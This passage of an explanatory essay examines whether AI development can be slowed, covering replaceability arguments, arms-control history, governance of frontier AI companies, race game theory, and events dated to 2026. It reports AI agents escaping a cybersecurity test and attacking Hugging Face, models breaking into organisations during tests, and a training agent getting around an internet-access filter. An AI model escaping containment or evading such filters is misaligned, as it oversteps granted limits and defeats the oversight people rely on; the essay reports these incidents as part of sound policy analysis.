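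This is about a fifth of the work she appears to do. The share would be larger if the replacement needed months of training before he was useful, and smaller if the company's other engineers could cover the work while the post was empty. Her effect also depends on where the person she displaces goes. If he joins a rival AI company rather than becoming a teacher, his work there is part of her effect on AI.

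A well-meaning person can do harm by taking the place of someone more skilled. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a passer-by who pushes paramedics aside to revive an injured man. She saves his life but damages his spine, which the paramedics would not have done. Similarly, someone who joins a safety team out of concern about AI, and keeps out a better researcher, makes the team less effective than it would have been without her.

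Differences in values matter most when two candidates for a job would use its powers differently. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a man who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with far more zeal. On results alone George should accept, though Williams thought his deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse. An AI engineer who would report a failed safety test is in George's position if her replacement would keep quiet about it. The comparison doesn't apply to a job making a model cheaper to run if she and her replacement would do it the same way.

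*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* considers the opposite case, a workplace where every serious applicant wants the same thing. There, a person makes a difference by having a rare skill, by taking a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, or by freeing the next-best candidate to do good work elsewhere. The post's example of someone likely to find a job that would otherwise stay empty is a machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity.

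### Joining an AI company to make it safer

All of this matters to the many people worried about AI who must decide whether to work for a company whose product they fear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was going to Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models. He said publicly that he thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

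People who defend such a move argue that the company will train its next model whether or not they join. Its employees decide which dangers to test for and how to train the model to behave, and they can study unreleased models. If worried people stay away, the company will fill most of these jobs with people who worry less. A good safety practice may also spread to other companies, as Dario Amodei hopes will happen through his "Race to the Top". On this view, refusing to join barely slows the company and gives up the chance to make it more careful.

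However, safety work helps the company as well as the public. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and a company with a respected safety team can more easily recruit engineers and reassure officials. Glover's point about the respectability of weapons research applies here. TheZvi objects to Amodei's strategy that a company racing to set an example also leads others to race. On a smaller scale, this objection applies to everyone who helps the company race.

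Working at an AI company can also distort the employee's own judgment. MacAskill concedes that people in lucrative jobs may gradually adopt their colleagues' outlook, and he suggests announcing one's intentions in advance so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An employee who owns shares in the company has a further reason to find its plans acceptable. After three years, she may no longer want to raise the objections she joined to make.

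The argument from replaceability can be used selectively. A recruit who says that the harm would happen without her, but that the good depends on her, has to explain why she is replaceable in one case and not the other. She may have an answer, if her replacement would have written the same code but not raised the same objections. But this answer is less convincing for the most attractive jobs. Most applicants to a safety team are probably as worried about AI as she is, so her values add little there, and she has to rely on being better at the work. On a team that makes models more capable, she might well be the only worried candidate, but she would spend most of her time doing the work that worries her.

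The case for joining seems strongest for someone with an uncommon skill in safety research whose post would otherwise stay empty or go to someone much less able. That person should also be able to leave if the company stops listening. The case is much weaker for a gifted engineer who would work on making models more capable and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues through informal conversation. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google over its work on AI chips, may have been a similarly hard-to-replace engineer. For a less specialised job, neither joining nor refusing is likely to change much, and the person's other options should count for more.

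### If one company stops

A company can be more replaceable than its employees. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would turn to OpenAI and Google, which would also try to hire its researchers. If chip factories were already making as many chips as they could, other buyers would take the chips Anthropic no longer wanted, and the total would not fall. Similarly, when the number of places for barristers is fixed, having one fewer applicant leaves no place empty.

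But a rival would not do quite the same thing at the same time. If the company that stops was six months ahead and its rivals do not speed up, the world gets its most capable model up to six months later. If the company was behind, its departure may barely affect the date. Rivals might also hurry to win its customers, or slow down because they have one fewer competitor. Either reaction would change how much of the company's work they replace.

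A company that says "we build it because others would" usually adds that it will build more safely. These claims are consistent, since others might cause the same harm without taking the same extra care. But the benefit of that care must also outweigh any harm from the company's presence speeding up the others, which is hard to check from inside the company. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. The delay affects when Anthropic has the model, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can yet tell whether they used the time to get ahead.

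A government can also change how replaceable a company is. If it orders only one company to hold back a model, rivals can serve that company's customers, but if the order covers every domestic company, only foreign rivals can.

### Does technology take its course?

The claim that China will not stop is often part of a larger belief that useful technologies arrive once the necessary knowledge exists, whatever anyone wants. Scholars call this technological determinism, and many use the term as an insult. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, took the idea more seriously in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people can have a lot of freedom over technology in the short run and on a small scale, but that competition leaves whole societies with much less over the long run.

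He called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies make different choices about a new technology. If it makes its adopters richer or stronger, they can conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying it. After enough time, nearly every surviving society has the technology, although nobody was forced to adopt it at the start. Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign trade and technology for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, Japan had railways, modern factories and a modern navy.

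Dafoe's mechanism is only as strong as the competition that drives it. A technology has to give its owners a real advantage that they can use against those who abstain. The mechanism also does little to determine when a technology is adopted. Japan's isolation ended only after more than two hundred years. For AI, a delay of even a few years might matter a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control more capable systems. Even if superintelligence is inevitable in the long run, it doesn't follow that it must arrive in 2028, or that the first country to build it will have no choice about the safeguards.

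Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people restrain valuable technologies fairly often. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and several kinds of medical research. She also questioned whether countries developing AI must be in an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side prefers to have the weapon if the other does. If the first superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, including its builders, a country gains nothing by building it first.

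The legal scholar Matthijs Maas pointed out in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such cases are easy to overlook, because a technology that nobody built leaves little to notice. This is a reason to doubt that restraint always fails. But not every abandoned project is a success for restraint, since governments and companies drop many because they cost too much or work badly, and only some out of concern for the consequences.

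### When restraint has lasted

Biological weapons are one of the clearest examples of both deliberate restraint and its limits. According to Tucker's *In the Shadow of Anthrax* (2002), armies have rarely used them partly because people have an innate revulsion against using disease as a weapon. This revulsion did not stop Japan from spreading plague in China during the Second World War, or the United States from building up a stockpile afterwards.

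In 1963, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was working in the American arms control agency and wanted to end the country's biological weapons programme. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that only President Johnson had to be persuaded. Meselson wrote papers urging the agency to take up the subject. Its director, William Foster, thought the president's national security team should handle it, but McGeorge Bundy, who led that team, replied that he was too busy and told Foster to do it. Little happened for some time. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972.

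It is hard to say how much of this to credit to Meselson. Other scientists were campaigning too, and American generals had less use for germs than for the nuclear weapons they already had. But he seems harder to replace than a scientist in a weapons laboratory, which had a budget and would have hired someone else to fill the job. Nobody was recruiting biologists to spend years pressing officials about a weapon most of them never thought about.

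The ban had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which ran for about two more decades. Nuclear weapons have been easier to monitor, because making the material for a bomb takes rare equipment and large plants that inspectors can visit. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Several countries that could have built them chose not to, helped by treaties, inspections and the protection of allies. But none of the first five nuclear powers has given up its weapons.

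Maas drew on this history in an earlier article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), to argue that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when they do not stop it, and that organised groups of experts can persuade governments to negotiate. In these cases, restraint lasted best when countries expected to lose little by it and could see whether others were cheating, and when a few suppliers controlled something every developer needed. Widespread revulsion at the technology also helped, as did experts who kept officials interested after the public had moved on.

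AI meets some of these conditions much better than others. It meets the first poorly, because companies and armies expect to gain a great deal from more capable models. Nixon gave up a weapon of doubtful use, whereas a president who stopped frontier AI would give up something businesses already pay billions for. Few people feel about chatbots as they do about plague, although a majority of Americans tell pollsters they favour a pause. The experts are organised, but they disagree about the danger, and many work for the companies.

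AI's supply chain looks more like that of nuclear weapons than that of biological weapons. Every frontier developer depends on the same few chip factories, and it is hard to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count chips and watch the largest sites. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were computing, especially if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. And unlike a uranium plant, a finished model is a file that a spy can copy.

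The American official is probably right that China would not stop just because the United States did. But China might stop if both countries could stop together and check on each other. A Chinese official can make the same argument about America, and the behavior each official describes is partly a response to what their own country does. If both countries would prefer a slower pace, an agreement between them would make each less replaceable. Lifland thinks this kind of agreement is probably necessary.

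Restraint may be worthwhile even if it is brief. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Nobody could force them to comply, and any laboratory that went ahead might have made an important discovery. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where the scientists agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. They had given up a few months of research, and their field was small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one hall.

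## What the head of an AI company can decide

Only a few people run the frontier AI companies, and in 2026 several of them said they would like AI to advance more slowly. Most of these added that their own company could not slow down unless others did. How true that is depends on what chief executives can decide, who can overrule them, and how their rivals respond.

### The powers of the job

A board of directors hires a chief executive and leaves most decisions to that person. Chief executives can usually decide when a large training run starts, how long the company tests the finished model, and when customers get it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

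Chief executives also divide chips and researchers between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders rarely see how much goes to each, so a company can cut its safety work without announcing it.

Heads of AI companies also have considerable choice over what to disclose. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. TheZvi reports that both companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

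The head of an AI company can also decide what the company lobbies for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wants governments to have authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of calling for restraint while paying lobbyists to prevent it. He cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards no government yet requires.

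Other people can stop or punish nearly all of these decisions. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever controls the shareholders' votes can usually replace the board. Researchers can leave, investors can refuse to pay for the next data centre, and customers can move to a rival. A company may also have a veto point, a position whose holder can stop a decision that others have approved. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can halt a release even if Altman wants it. A government can do the same from outside, as Lutnick did when he ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

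### Who chooses the board

| Company | Head of its AI work | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust elects the majority, and the seven founders have most of the votes for the rest |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, under Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have just over half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of the votes |
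| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk, who has most of SpaceX's votes |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy in November. Shares in that class carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A single special share carries the other 50.1%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and the seven founders hold it through a company in which each has one vote. A second Financial Express article, also titled *Anthropic IPO*, adds that each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6%. Together the seven therefore have about 61% of the votes:

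50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3.

Amodei has one of the seven votes on how to use the special share. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has another, so the other five founders could outvote them.

The founders' votes do not control the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, who could dismiss Dario Amodei. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled in this way from some of its usual rules, including the one requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

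At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but most of the foundation's own directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and Microsoft cannot vote them out, even though it owned about 27% of the company after the October 2025 reorganisation.

Zuckerberg and Musk are the most secure, because shareholders could not remove either man without his own votes. They are therefore freer than the others to slow down, but it is also harder for anyone else to make them do so. Hassabis is at the other extreme, because he runs one division of Google and answers to Pichai. He can argue for a slower pace but cannot commit the company to one.

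### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. The four were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The four directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

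Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, which also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who now regretted his part in the dismissal, was among them. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

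OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled little more than OpenAI's name.

Altman did not have the power to reinstate himself. He came back because Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, offered the staff jobs and nearly all of them were ready to accept. He might have stayed out if the directors had explained their decision better or if Microsoft had stayed neutral. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

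Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if the directors they appoint ever dismissed Amodei. A chief executive who wanted to stop building more capable models might not have the staff's support either. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could back Altman and protect the value of their shares at the same time, but an executive who announced a long pause would be asking staff to give up money.

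### Two kinds of race

Executives who say they cannot slow down alone usually mean that rivals would take their customers and build much the same models anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. The payoffs below are illustrative figures for two companies, A and B. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

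| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3 if both had slowed.

An assurance game looks similar from outside, but each company would rather slow down if it were sure that the other would.

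| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that doubts that its rival will slow down may race in either game, so we can't tell which game two companies are playing by watching them race. It depends on what each would do if it knew that the other had slowed down.

Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game also matters for conditional commitments, which are promises to slow down or stop if named others do the same. Suppose companies A and B exchange such promises and nobody can enforce them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own, and both know this, so neither has reason to trust the other. In the assurance game, a company that expects its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too, so the promises only need to make each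 side confident enough that the other will. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half.

A promise can work in a prisoner's dilemma if breaking it costs enough. A fine of more than one point would do here, because racing against a slower rival would then be worth less than 3. Quick discovery helps too. Suppose that the payoffs arrive every month, and that B races for the rest of the year once it catches A cheating. If both keep their promises, A gets 36 points over the year. If A races from January and B finds out after *d* months, A gets

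4*d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 + 3*d*,

which is more than 36 only if A hides what it is doing for over eight months. Outside evaluators would make that difficult. But A could also wait and cheat in December, when B would have no time left to respond. If the first superintelligence settles the race, there will be a last month of this kind.

Which game the companies are in depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. Imagine that two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100 points, and that slow development is safe. If both slow down, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50. A company that races against a slower rival has a 90% chance of finishing first, but there is a probability *r* that racing causes a disaster, which costs it 100 points and leaves no prize. Racing is then worth

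90 × (1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 90 − 190*r*,

which is more than 50 only if *r* is below about 21%. Above that, the company would rather slow down if its rival does. If a disaster costs 1,000 points, the figure falls below 4%. An executive who counts only the company's losses may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who believes the same facts but counts everybody's losses is in an assurance game.

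*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more elaborate model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race endlessly if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

### What makes a race more dangerous

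The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

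Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is tempted to overtake if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

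The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous, which is the model's most surprising result. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 4 and *e* is 1:

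| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |

A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety severely. A team that knows nothing about its rivals is less sure that a small cut will win the race, so it cuts safety less.

This seems to count against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, but the teams in the model choose a safety level once and cannot make agreements. When companies have agreed to slow down, each needs to know that the others are complying, which outside evaluators could check. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that hidden capabilities do harm in that case. Without an agreement, publishing how close the race is might still make it worse.

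Racing leaves all the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) works out a team's average payoff, which is about 0.11 with five fully informed teams and the values above, compared with 0.20 if all five took every precaution. A windfall clause is a promise to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing the race less bad. If it halved the enmity, the chance of disaster with five teams would fall from 45% to about 27%.

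The model assumes a single winner and no accidents along the way. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster but risk setbacks of their own, and the risk grows the more often they ignore precautions. A company in that position has a selfish reason to be careful. Applying the model to real companies also requires care in counting the teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 projects on general AI in 37 countries in 2020, but a leader's choice of safety depends on the runner-up, and most of those projects are far behind the leader.

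### Promises and refusals in early 2026

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed the pace of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. When asked at another session whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei also preferred a slower pace, but according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said the obstacle was that America's adversaries were building the same technology about as fast and would be hard to hold to an agreement. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

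Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two men meant what they said, an assurance game is a better description, at least of the American companies, because each would slow down if he knew the others would. But that is easy to say on a stage. About two weeks later, on 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models.

Later that month, Anthropic weakened its main promise about slowing down. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had also let it relax its requirements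 if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Amodei was less willing to compromise with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. He insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms.

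Altman said OpenAI's contract contained similar limits. He later admitted the deal had looked opportunistic and added clearer language on surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

Anthropic kept working with the security services. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Amodei was clearly free to refuse the Defense Department, and he accepted a large loss to do so. But Anthropic was easy to replace as a supplier, and the department found another almost at once. If his refusal changed how the military uses AI, it probably did so through the limits that OpenAI then felt obliged to write into its own contract.

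In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies prepare a way to slow down or pause together. The leading companies would all have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A conditional commitment like this can work in an assurance game. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to keep its promise, because at least one rival would always refuse to join.

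### Slowing down after an accident

OpenAI then slowed down without any agreement. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

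Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during their own tests, also paused some training that summer. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Other companies carried on, and Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause evidently did not ruin the company. But the breach had changed OpenAI's incentives, because carrying on as before could have led to another attack and a harsher response from government. The breach resembles the private setbacks in *To regulate or not* more than the shared disaster in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and we can infer little from this case about whether a company would slow down before such an accident.

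OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned work.

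OpenAI's main rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He argued that an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators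 in even if its rivals did not.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, customers would get new models later, but the companies might still use them internally to build the next ones. Zuckerberg did not join in. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

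OpenAI copied the promise about evaluators within hours, which is some evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top". But this was also the easiest part of the plan to adopt, since evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves. Companies that want to go further face a legal obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that rivals who agree to develop products more slowly may break American competition law, and that the existing exemption for joint research only partly protects them. The law may therefore stop companies from giving each other the assurances that an assurance game requires. Altman said that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

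Critics suspected the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, said that companies that didn't want to build superintelligence could simply agree not to. Amodei answers that voluntary agreements leave out anyone unwilling to join, so regulating all American frontier companies would work better. The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, gave him little encouragement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes Trump's refusal to slow down and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold China back. The White House accord that followed two weeks later was voluntary.

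On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model without making it conditional on what rivals did. That delay, the months that Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI's pauses show that an executive can slow down alone, at least for a short time. These delays lasted between two weeks and about four months. No frontier company has yet tried to hold back by itself for the year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

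Anthropic waits fourteen days before using a new model to build better ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, so he apparently thinks competition prevents Anthropic from waiting longer than fourteen days on its own. He has been less clear about what he would want if everyone could stop. TheZvi, repeating a request from the blogger Scott Alexander, asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant company and country. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might get ahead, but that reason would not apply if they stopped too.

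## What AI employees can change by objecting, organising or leaving

A chief executive can order a training run but needs researchers to carry it out, and few people have the skills to do so. Researchers also know what goes on inside the company, and outsiders tend to believe them when they criticise it. They therefore have some influence even over decisions they have no authority to make.

### Skill, knowledge and credibility

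Employees with scarce skills can influence a company by refusing a task, but only if the company can't quickly give it to someone else. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to compete for secret military work. Bloomberg reported that the nine were influential among their colleagues and that executives postponed the feature.

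Inside knowledge is most useful early on and in private. An engineer who sees a model fail a safety test can tell her manager before the release, when the problem is easier to fix. If the manager ignores her, she can report it to a regulator, who may have no other way of finding out. Objecting internally is probably the most common thing worried employees do, but it is the hardest to evaluate, because outsiders seldom hear about the objections that succeed and hear about only some of those that fail, usually when somebody leaves. According to The American Bazaar, for example, Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, reportedly complained in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

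Employees who sign a public letter or resign publicly rely on their credibility. Someone who gives up a well-paid job is hard to accuse of advertising her employer's product, and she can speak more freely afterwards. TheZvi says that AI companies, and Anthropic especially, discourage current staff from discussing whether AI could destroy humanity, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. A collective letter lets people speak and keep their jobs, because a company can't easily fire a thousand signatories.

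Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google over its work on faster AI chips mainly deprived the company of his skills. He wrote that he enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, but had to quit because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His direct effect depends on how well Google can replace him. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic a few weeks earlier, had his effect almost entirely by writing things that other people read.

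### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his best-known claim, that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

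The rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, was about why people at AI companies keep building the technology despite the danger. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the danger. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible. Preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it was happening anyway. He accepted that his own departure would not slow the race.

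Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Newspapers called him a whistleblower, although he gave an informed forecast rather than revealing a secret.

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day and more than 170 million by late September. X counts a view whenever it shows someone a post, so the number of people who read it will be far smaller. Within an hour and a half of the post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for preventing it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two more of the company's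 safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

### What Congress did

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for years, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room to ask how much time they had. But a senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

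The House had only four working days left before the November election. By 15 September, senators had three AI bills under way, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026). Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that only a weak measure about electricity costs had a plausible chance before the election.

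Hearings were easier to arrange than votes. A Senate subcommittee questioned AI researchers about rogue AI agents, and an observer quoted by TheZvi was surprised by how much the senators already knew. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. In New York, the speaker of the city council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of local bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

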